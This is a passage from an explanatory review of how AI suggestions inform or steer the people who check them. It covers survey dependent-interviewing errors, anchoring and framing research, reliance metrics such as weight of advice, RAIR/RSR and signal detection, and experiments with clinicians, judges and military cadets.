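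With the proactive form, people may confirm an old answer that is no longer true, or never was. In *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures of Change*, Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014) note that the method reduces overestimates of change but could also encourage satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer. Researchers usually can't tell how often people confirm a false answer, because they don't know the true one and can't deliberately give false information to respondents in a national survey.

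Eggs and Jäckle used a mistake in a German panel study of welfare recipients, which asked households each year about unemployment benefit II, a means-tested payment. While preparing the fourth round, staff wrongly coded 393 households as still receiving the benefit at the previous interview, although each had said then that its payments had ended. Interviewers told these people that they had reported receiving the benefit, and asked until when they had received it. Interviewers did not ask whether the reminder was right, so people had to interrupt to correct it.

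Only 30.1% did. Another 46.8% said the benefit had stopped between the two interviews, 17.8% said it was still running, and 5.3% said it had stopped and started again.

Some of the people who went along with the reminder were right to do so, because they had wrongly denied receiving the benefit a year earlier. Eggs and Jäckle could identify them by linking 354 of the households to official payment records:

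| According to the records | Households | Accepted the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder was actually right | 74 | 91.9% |
| Reminder was wrong | 280 | 64.3% |

The reminder therefore both informed and steered. It led 68 households to correct an earlier false report, and 180 to accept a false statement about their own lives. Households accepted a correct reminder more often than a wrong one, but only by 28 percentage points. The study had no group that answered without a reminder, but all 280 households in the second row had given the right answer at the previous interview, so most of them had presumably known it once.

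Eggs and Jäckle found that accepting the false reminder had much more to do with the difficulty of remembering than with carelessness. Of those whose payments had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, 80.4% accepted it, compared with 48.2% of those whose payments had ended at least 14 months before. People who had stopped and restarted the benefit within about a year were also more likely to accept it. People who seemed bored, rounded their figures or often answered "don't know" were not. With 280 households and rough measures of motivation, the study could have missed a modest effect of carelessness. Even so, urging reviewers to try harder may achieve less than making the facts easier to check.

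At the new interview, people who accepted the reminder misreported their current benefit status in 12.0% of cases, compared with 1.0% among those who had objected. The more serious errors were in their benefit histories, where many gave an end date for payments that had already stopped before the earlier interview.

A similar mistake occurred in an American survey. Aughinbaugh and Gardecki (2008), as summarised by Eggs and Jäckle, studied 610 people whom interviewers had reminded of their answer from two rounds earlier instead of their most recent answer, which was the opposite. Only a third corrected the reminder, and people who scored higher on an intelligence test did so more often. However, the researchers had no payment records, so some of the reminders may have been true.

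These results weaken an assumption behind the physician query rules, that people who know more than the questioner will resist a wrong suggestion. The German households knew more about their own benefits than the interviewers did. But the interviewers attributed the false answer to the respondents themselves, and people may find it harder to contradict something they reportedly said than something an AI system said.

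### Checking another coder's work

Survey organisations also have people check one another's work. When someone describes their occupation in their own words, a coder assigns the description a number from a standard list, and a second coder may verify it. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first coder's number and accepts or changes it. In independent verification, the second coder assigns a number without seeing the first coder's, and someone settles any disagreements.

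Independent coding has a larger advantage here than for yes/no questions, because two coders who both get a description wrong will often choose different wrong numbers. Suppose two coders each get 10% of 1,000 descriptions wrong, independently. Both will be wrong on about 10 of them. If they choose the same wrong number on half of those, only 5 of the first coder's 100 errors will go undetected, but someone will have to settle about 185 disagreements. Dependent verification avoids most of that work. But if the second coder accepted wrong numbers as often as the German households accepted the wrong reminder, about 64 of the 100 errors would remain.

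Why would a trained coder accept a wrong number? Lyberg and colleagues proposed four principles in 2012, which Beck and colleagues summarise and later tested in part on AI labels:

1. People try to save mental effort. Accepting a number is quicker than searching the list for a better one.
2. People use rules of thumb. A verifier who found no errors in the first few descriptions may stop looking closely.
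3. Liking, similarity and trust can outweigh reasoning. A number from a respected colleague may get less scrutiny.
4. People expect logic in a system and not randomness. If a number looks odd, the verifier may assume that some coding rule explains it.

The German results only partly fit the first principle. They suggest that people save effort when a task is hard, but not that the same people do so on every task. The fourth principle may be especially relevant to AI output, because a reviewer who can't explain an answer may assume the system detected something they missed. This principle is also the hardest to test. Beck and colleagues derived no hypothesis from it because they could not observe what their annotators assumed about the system.

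### When following the question is reasonable

The way someone asks a question can reveal what they know, and a sensible person will use that information, so a change in people's answers is not always a bias. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent frames are interchangeable only if they are also "information equivalent", meaning that nobody could infer anything relevant to the choice from the speaker's decision to use one frame over the other.

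Everyday descriptions often fail this test. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that speakers were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full, and that listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to guess that it had, so they learned something true from the wording. Similarly, people who use the television list as a guide to normal viewing assume that its author knew the normal range, which would usually be a good guess.

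Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect by themselves. Students rated a basketball player on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave him 4.93 when they read that he had "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 when they read that he had "missed 60%". Other students read the same descriptions but guessed what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Their guesses were 42% after reading "made" and 49% after reading "missed". The researchers then passed each guess to a new student, who read both halves of the player's record ("made 40%" and "missed 60%"). These students rated the player 5.50 if the guess came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". Inference alone produced a framing effect about half as large as the original (*d* = 0.40 against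 0.81), though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

If inference causes the effect, people who already know what is typical should show less of it. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues gave 364 people a quiz about professional basketball. In the model they fitted to the ratings, the gap between the two frames was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong and 0.56 points for those who got every question right. Basketball knowledge made no difference to a framing effect in a medical question. In an unplanned analysis, however, the expected pattern appeared among women, but men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

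People may also stop drawing inferences when they have reason to distrust the speaker. When speakers and listeners competed in an experiment that Leong (2018) presented, speakers no longer chose their words in the usual informative way, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different frames. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that carry different information.

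Inference can't explain everything, however. In the wheel of fortune experiment, people watched a random process produce the number, so it held no information about the United Nations. They might still have assumed that the researcher had a reason to ask about it. That assumption can't explain the results of another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups could see the whole problem, so the order of the numbers held no hint about the answer. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there.

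Random anchors do not always affect people's judgments. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that a random number influenced how much people would pay for ordinary goods. Collins recounts in *Replicating anchoring effects* that when Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the experiment, they found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. Results about prices may not carry over to questions of fact, but these suggest that a reviewer won't necessarily follow every number on the screen.

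How far a reviewer should move toward a suggested figure depends on how accurate its source is. If a reviewer and an AI system make independent estimates of equal accuracy, the average of the two will usually be better than either, so the reviewer should move halfway to the AI's figure, which is an anchoring index of 0.5. For a number from a wheel of fortune, the ideal index is 0, so the observed 0.36 is too high. An index of 0.36 would be too low if the figure came from an AI system much more accurate than the reviewer.

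Reasonable trust can still lead to wrong answers. The German households had good reason to believe the reminder, since such reminders come from the survey's own records and are normally right. By accepting it, they put false dates into the data.

The wording of a standard review form is easier to judge than an AI system's suggested answer. The suggestion varies from item to item and may contain real information about each one. A question that is the same for every item, such as "Is this figure correct?", can't help the reviewer tell a good figure from a bad one. If rewording the question would change which figures the reviewer accepts, that change wouldn't reflect any knowledge about the figures.

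## How can one measure whether a suggestion informed or steered?

Eggs and Jäckle could separate a reminder's informing effect from its steering effect because payment records showed which reminders were true. In most tests of AI suggestions, researchers likewise find out which suggestions were right, then compare what reviewers did in those cases with what they did when the suggestion was wrong.

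### Accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong

The simplest test is to measure reviewers' accuracy separately on the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong, and compare each with the accuracy of unassisted reviewers. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes/no items, and reviewers working alone get 70% right in both sets. One group then sees the AI's verdicts, and another sees only the evidence the AI found.

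| | Working alone | With verdicts | With evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the AI is right (80 items) | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) | 64 (80%) |
| Right answers where the AI is wrong (20 items) | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right answers overall | 70% | 80% | 78% |

Reviewers who see verdicts are two points more accurate on average than those who see evidence, but their catch rate is 30 points lower. They do much worse on the AI's errors than they would have alone, which shows that they rely on it too much. Their overall accuracy is also no better than the AI's 80%. Evidence improves reviewers' accuracy where the AI is right without reducing it where the AI is wrong.

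Which kind of help is better depends partly on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share p of the items, reviewers' accuracy is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) with verdicts and 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) with evidence. The two are equal at p = 0.75. Below that, whether because the AI is less accurate or the items are harder, evidence also gives higher average accuracy. The harm done by each kind of mistake matters too. Reviewers with verdicts reject 8 right outputs and accept 12 wrong ones, while reviewers with evidence reject 16 and accept 6. Evidence is therefore better if accepting a wrong output does more than one and a third times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

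*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 measured over-reliance, usually as the acceptance of wrong advice. By that definition, the reviewers who see the AI's verdicts over-rely on 12 of the 20 items the AI gets wrong. But reviewers working alone also get six of those 20 items wrong, so the verdicts account for only about half of the 12.

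*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why the split matters, using an experiment with AI advice that drew on several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no sign that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

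The test needs known right answers and plenty of AI errors. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20 errors, the 95% margin of error around that 40% is about plus or minus 21 points. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors in 1,000 items, so testing a more accurate AI requires more items. Baselines also go out of date. Jain and colleagues found that as their raters improved with practice, even showing them evidence stopped helping. If the researchers had compared practised raters who had help with beginners who had none, they would have credited the AI with the effect of practice.

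### How far the advice moves an estimate

A comparison between groups doesn't show whose mind the suggestion changed. To find out, researchers ask each person for an answer before and after the advice. When the answers are numbers, they usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. The weight given to the AI estimate is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The measure resembles the anchoring index but starts from each person's own first answer.

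Giving the advice a weight of 0.5 can be the best choice. Let H be the average squared error of the person's own estimates and A that of the advice, and suppose the errors are independent and neither source is systematically too high or too low. If the final answer gives the advice a weight of w, its average squared error is (1 − w)²H + w²A, which is smallest when w = H / (H + A). If the two sources are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and the average squared error is half that of either source alone. If the AI's typical error is half as large as the person's, A is a quarter of H and the best weight is 0.8. If the two sets of errors also have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, and including the person's own estimate does not improve accuracy.

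Most people give advice less weight than this. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when experimenters described the adviser as poor and 0.48 when they described the adviser as good. Bailey and colleagues could determine the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results and left accuracy out of their main model. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 46 people judge the direction of moving dots with advice from artificial advisers that were, on average, about as accurate as the participants. The participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, although about 0.5 would have been best.

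The average weight a reviewer gives AI advice doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Suppose 80% of an AI's estimates are close to the truth. One reviewer moves halfway toward every estimate, giving each a weight of 0.5. Another gives the good estimates a weight of 0.6 and the bad ones 0.1. Both have an average weight of 0.5 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 for the second), but only the second can tell good estimates from bad. Researchers should report the weight separately for right and wrong advice, and treat the gap between the two as the sign that the advice informed the reviewer.

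The formula is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and tiny differences between the two produce extreme values, so Zonca and colleagues dropped trials where they were less than five degrees apart. Researchers often set negative weights to zero, which hides cases where people moved away from the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that an average weight may come from a mixture of strategies. If half the reviewers keep their own answer and half copy the AI, the mean is 0.5 although no one compromised.

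Finally, people change their answers for reasons other than advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In their statistical model, the AI's figure had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier figure. Some of that apparent influence may not have come from the AI. If an expert's first estimate was unusually high, the second would probably be lower, and so closer to any accurate figure, whether or not the expert had seen it. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change to expect without advice.

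### Which answers reviewers change

Many reviewers choose between fixed answers, so they can't move part of the way. For these tasks, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where right advice turned a wrong first answer into a right one / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right
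- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right first answer despite wrong advice / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

In the worked case, reviewers start out wrong on 24 of the items where the AI is right, and right on 14 of the items where it is wrong. We assume they change an answer only to adopt the AI's. With verdicts, they correct 16 of the 24 (a RAIR of 67%) and keep 8 of the 14 (an RSR of 57%). With evidence only, they correct 8 of the 24 (33%) and keep all 14 (100%).

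RAIR can rise while RSR falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based ones, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A researcher who reported only RAIR would have recommended the examples and missed the drop in RSR.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Rosbach and colleagues measured how often wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct estimate, and reported a rate of about 7%. In the worked case, verdicts overturn six correct answers, which is 6% of all the items but 43% of the 14 items where this could happen.

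Neither measure covers items where the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If a reviewer and an AI make the same mistake, the AI's agreement may stop the reviewer from thinking again, and this harm wouldn't appear in either figure. Both measures also require a first answer. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, so reviewers who see the suggestion from the start could be easier to steer than the people in these studies.

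### Sensitivity and the evidence people require

A suggestion can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Signal detection theory describes this by separating sensitivity, or how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, from the criterion, or how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes". Both come from the hit rate H (the share of real cases that get a "yes") and the false alarm rate F (the share of other cases that get a "yes"):

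d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The person leans toward "no" if c is positive and toward "yes" if c is negative.

Suppose a radiologist working alone says "tumour" for 70% of the scans that show one and 30% of those that don't. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.05 and a criterion (c) of 0. With an AI's recommendations, the rates rise to 80% and 42%. Sensitivity barely changes, at 1.04, but the criterion falls to −0.32. If half the scans show a tumour, accuracy drops from 70% to 69%, a difference that few evaluations would detect, but 12 more of every 100 healthy patients get a false alarm.

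Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words that included misleading clues, and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Participants did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it. All the AI help came from prepared GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions. The table compares the criterion in four of them with that in the control group, which had no AI help.

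| What participants saw | Change in c |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the conditions. All three groups that saw recommendations had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. The criterion also fell between practice and test for those who saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but an experiment on members of the public can't show that.

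Whether the shift was harmful is also debatable. The control group's criterion was about 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations moved people toward the neutral point. That would be bad for a forensic analyst who must avoid false accusations, the example Benk and Miller use, but could be good for a doctor looking for early signs of disease. With so few puzzles per person, the estimates of d′ are also noisy, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

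A lower criterion means more "yes" answers, which is movement toward the AI's answer only when the AI said "yes". To measure steering, researchers would therefore calculate c separately for items where the AI said "yes" and items where it said "no". Some gap between the two is reasonable. If the radiologist's AI were right 70% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the radiologist's, the best criterion would be about −0.8 after the AI said "tumour" and +0.8 after it said "no tumour". Only a larger gap would mean the radiologist was giving the AI too much weight.

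### Switching the suggestion

An AI's real suggestions depend on the facts, so when reviewers agree with one, it is hard to tell whether the suggestion or the facts persuaded them. Researchers can separate the two effects by randomly assigning different suggestions to reviewers of the same item. The invented figures below show the share of reviewers who call a sentence accurate.

| | AI suggests "accurate" | AI suggests "inaccurate" |
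|---|---|---|
| Sentence is accurate | 90% | 60% |
| Sentence is inaccurate | 55% | 25% |

The effect of the suggestion is the average difference between the columns, 30 percentage points. The effect of the facts is the average difference between the rows, 35 points. The AI's suggestion therefore affects reviewers' judgments almost as much as whether the sentence is true. If unassisted reviewers were right 70% of the time on both kinds of sentence, the effect of the facts would be 40 points for them, so the suggestions would also have made reviewers slightly less responsive to the facts.

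The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues comes close to this test. Besides the unaided annotators and those who saw GPT-4's labels, another group labeled the same excerpts with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. Because the excerpts were the same, systematic differences between the groups' labels must have come from the suggestions or from differences between the annotators. A full version of the test would also randomly assign opposite suggestions for each excerpt. In the German survey, people received a false suggestion by accident, which is half of the full test.

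Switched suggestions must be believable, because an invented error may be easier to spot than one the AI would really make, and the test would then understate steering. Some systems already produce both versions. The model that Jain and colleagues used sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same sentence in repeated runs, each with its own reasoning. But such sentences are harder than average, and people may be easier to steer on them.

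The test also penalises justified trust, because half the suggestions are wrong by design. If reviewers notice, they will stop trusting the AI and behave differently than they would at work. Researchers can reduce this by switching only a few suggestions among many real ones, but they must still correct the wrong answers before anyone uses them.

### An ideal reasoner with the same information

We can't tell whether reviewers trusted an AI too much without knowing how much trust would have been right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal reasoner who sees the item, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and who knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases. When the two answers differ, the ideal reasoner picks the one with the better expected result.

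The comparison uses four scores. In the worked case, always following the AI gives 80 right answers and always following the reviewer gives 70, so the baseline is 80. If the ideal reasoner would get 86, working together can add at most six right answers. Reviewers who see verdicts get 80, so they gain none of the six. They side with the AI on 22 of the 38 items where it contradicts their first answer. Suppose an ideal reasoner who had to side with the AI on exactly 22 of those items, but could choose which ones, would get 85. Then one of the six missing answers is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other five are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items.

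This distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave people law school admission questions and advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected that people had relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination. Telling these people to trust the AI less would have barely helped, but showing them which kinds of question the AI got wrong might have. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner gained little from their answers. Such an experiment can't show whether reviewers and an AI work well together.

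The results depend on how errors are scored. If accepting an AI error is penalized twice as heavily as rejecting a right answer, relying on the AI alone in the worked case loses 40 points and relying on unassisted reviewers loses 36, so the reviewers become the baseline. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every item is a different text, because there are no repeated copies of an item on which to measure how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that treats the outcomes in the data as predictable, which exaggerates what anyone could have achieved. A more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions.

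An ideal reasoner may also know things that the participants could not have known. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased decisions and found that only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Reviewers who have not been told how accurate an AI is may give its advice the wrong weight without being biased.

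Zonca and colleagues addressed this objection. Their ideal reasoner was a statistical model that learned about each adviser from the same feedback as the participants. Advice raised participants' accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. But when the adviser was 20 points more accurate than they were, participants finished 12 points below the model and 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying the adviser. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, and participants still made the same errors.

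People can also misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 70% chance of an infection because of one test result, and an AI that has read the same result also says 70%. The right answer is still 70%. But if the doctor treats the two opinions as independent, and infection was as likely as not before the test, multiplying the two odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or 84%. A doctor who prescribes treatment only above 80% would then treat this patient by mistake. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that an informative suggestion can make decisions worse in this way. In their model, the benefit of a suggestion is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly.

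The ideal reasoner can also help measure how much useful information reviewers left unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, ask how much better an ideal reasoner could do with both a person's decisions and some further information than with the decisions alone. To estimate this, one can train a model to predict the right answers from reviewers' final answers, then train it again with the AI's evidence added. If the predictions improve a lot, the reviewers missed something useful. If they improve only a little, either the reviewers had already used the evidence or it was worthless. One can test for steering by reversing the roles. If adding reviewers' answers doesn't improve a prediction based on the AI's answers, the review has contributed no information.

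### When nobody knows the right answers

Most of these tests require right answers, which organisations often lack. They can pay experts to label a sample without seeing the AI's suggestions. In live use, they can plant known errors. The switched-suggestion test can measure how strongly a suggestion sways reviewers without right answers, but it needs them to compare that influence with the effect of the facts. This makes it useful for subjective labels, where there may be no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly developed measures of reliance for tasks with fixed answers, and that text from generative AI may need different ones.

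Asking reviewers about their own work is a poor way to measure whether suggestions steered them. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who saw suggestions for the New York excerpts felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Across all conditions, annotators failed 11.6% of the questions that checked basic understanding, and suggestions made no significant difference to that rate. Neither the ratings nor the checks would have shown how much the labels had changed.

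Agreement between reviewers is more informative, but only if they did not all see the same suggestion. Two independent reviewers who are each right with probability p on yes/no items agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If both are right 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of the items, and an analyst can infer the 70% accuracy from the 58% agreement.

Now suppose each reviewer copies the AI on a random half of the items and judges the rest alone, and that the AI is right 80% of the time. Their true accuracy is 75%. They agree on 70.5% of the items, so the same formula would give an accuracy of 82%, seven points too high. Agreement is most misleading where the AI is wrong. Both reviewers give the AI's wrong answer on 42% of those items, compared with 9% if they had worked alone.

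The analyst can avoid this, without knowing any of the right answers, by comparing each assisted reviewer with an unassisted one. In this example they agree on 60% of the items. If the unassisted reviewer is right 70% of the time and the assisted one with probability q, they should agree with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). Setting this equal to 60% gives q = 75%, the true figure. Comparing unassisted reviewers with the AI in the same way gives the AI's accuracy of 80%.

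The calculation works only if unassisted reviewers make their mistakes independently of one another and of the AI. If they make some of the same mistakes, they agree more often than the formula assumes, and the analyst will overestimate their accuracy. A small sample that experts have labeled without seeing any AI output can show how large the overestimate is.

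## How far do AI recommendations move the people who check them?

Pathologists often estimate by eye the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, judged 20 images by eye, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

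With the AI, the average error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, since everyone worked alone first.

One common type of DNA test, however, depends on whether the share of tumour cells is above 25%, and by that standard the AI did slightly more harm than good. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted readings, experts moved their estimate across the 25% line to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these readings and wrong in 38, and those 38 are the 7% of readings that Rosbach and colleagues report as automation bias. Average accuracy can improve even when experts make this mistake. An expert who moves from 15% to 26% when the true share is 24% cuts the error from nine percentage points to two, but puts the sample on the wrong side of the line.

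In the researchers' statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. With the time limit, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and a still substantial 0.30 when it was further away. The gap between those two weights probably overstates this ability, because bad first estimates tend to improve on a second try anyway.

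### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The largest effects come from experiments in which researchers wrote the wrong advice themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

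These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of cases correctly without advice, wrong advice accounts for 40 points of the 60-point gap and right advice for the other 20.

A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 scans. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the least experienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they worked alone and 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

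Doctors may follow wrong advice even when they are free not to look at it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points per altered case. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger. The course did not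 make the doctors immune to wrong advice, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it helped.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an AI's real mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened where the AI was right and where it was wrong:

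| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The AI's answers informed the physicians overall, but in 17 cases they steered a physician away from the right answer. Those cases are 2% of all decisions, 18% of the AI's errors, and 35% of the cases in which a wrong AI answer could have replaced a physician's right one.

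AI advice can also change how doctors manage a patient without changing how they classify the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, some breast images came with a wrong AI estimate of the patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had classified the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right management, happened in 4.3% of evaluations. A study that scored only the classifications would have missed most of the harm.

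### Experts who mostly resist

Other experiments find much weaker effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120 the pathologist adopted the error and lost accuracy as a result. That is 0.2% of assisted readings and 10% of the AI's errors. The 10% is the better figure to compare with other studies, and it is still far below the mammography results. The pathologists used a real system that was right 98% of the time, while the mammography researchers had made theirs wrong on 30% of the later images.

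Courts provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what it calls the first real-world randomised trial of how an algorithm's risk scores affect judges' decisions. A judge received the scores and a recommendation for a random selection of people at their first hearing after arrest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, notes that the algorithm tended to be harsher than the judge when they disagreed. If the scores had steered the judge, they would mostly have led to more cash bail. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

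A modest effect doesn't prove that judges use the advice well, since they may be ignoring good scores along with bad ones. Researchers have trouble checking this because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Unlike a diagnosis, a risk score gives the judge a probability to weigh, so two judges who believe the same score can reasonably make different decisions.

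### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants judged whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

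On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it. Cadets switched about as often for a human analyst (6.1% of trials) as for an AI (6.5%). They switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than as still in training (4.6%).

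Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference between the groups, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice round, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, which gave the public good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove part of this difference, but five practice pictures measure skill only crudely.

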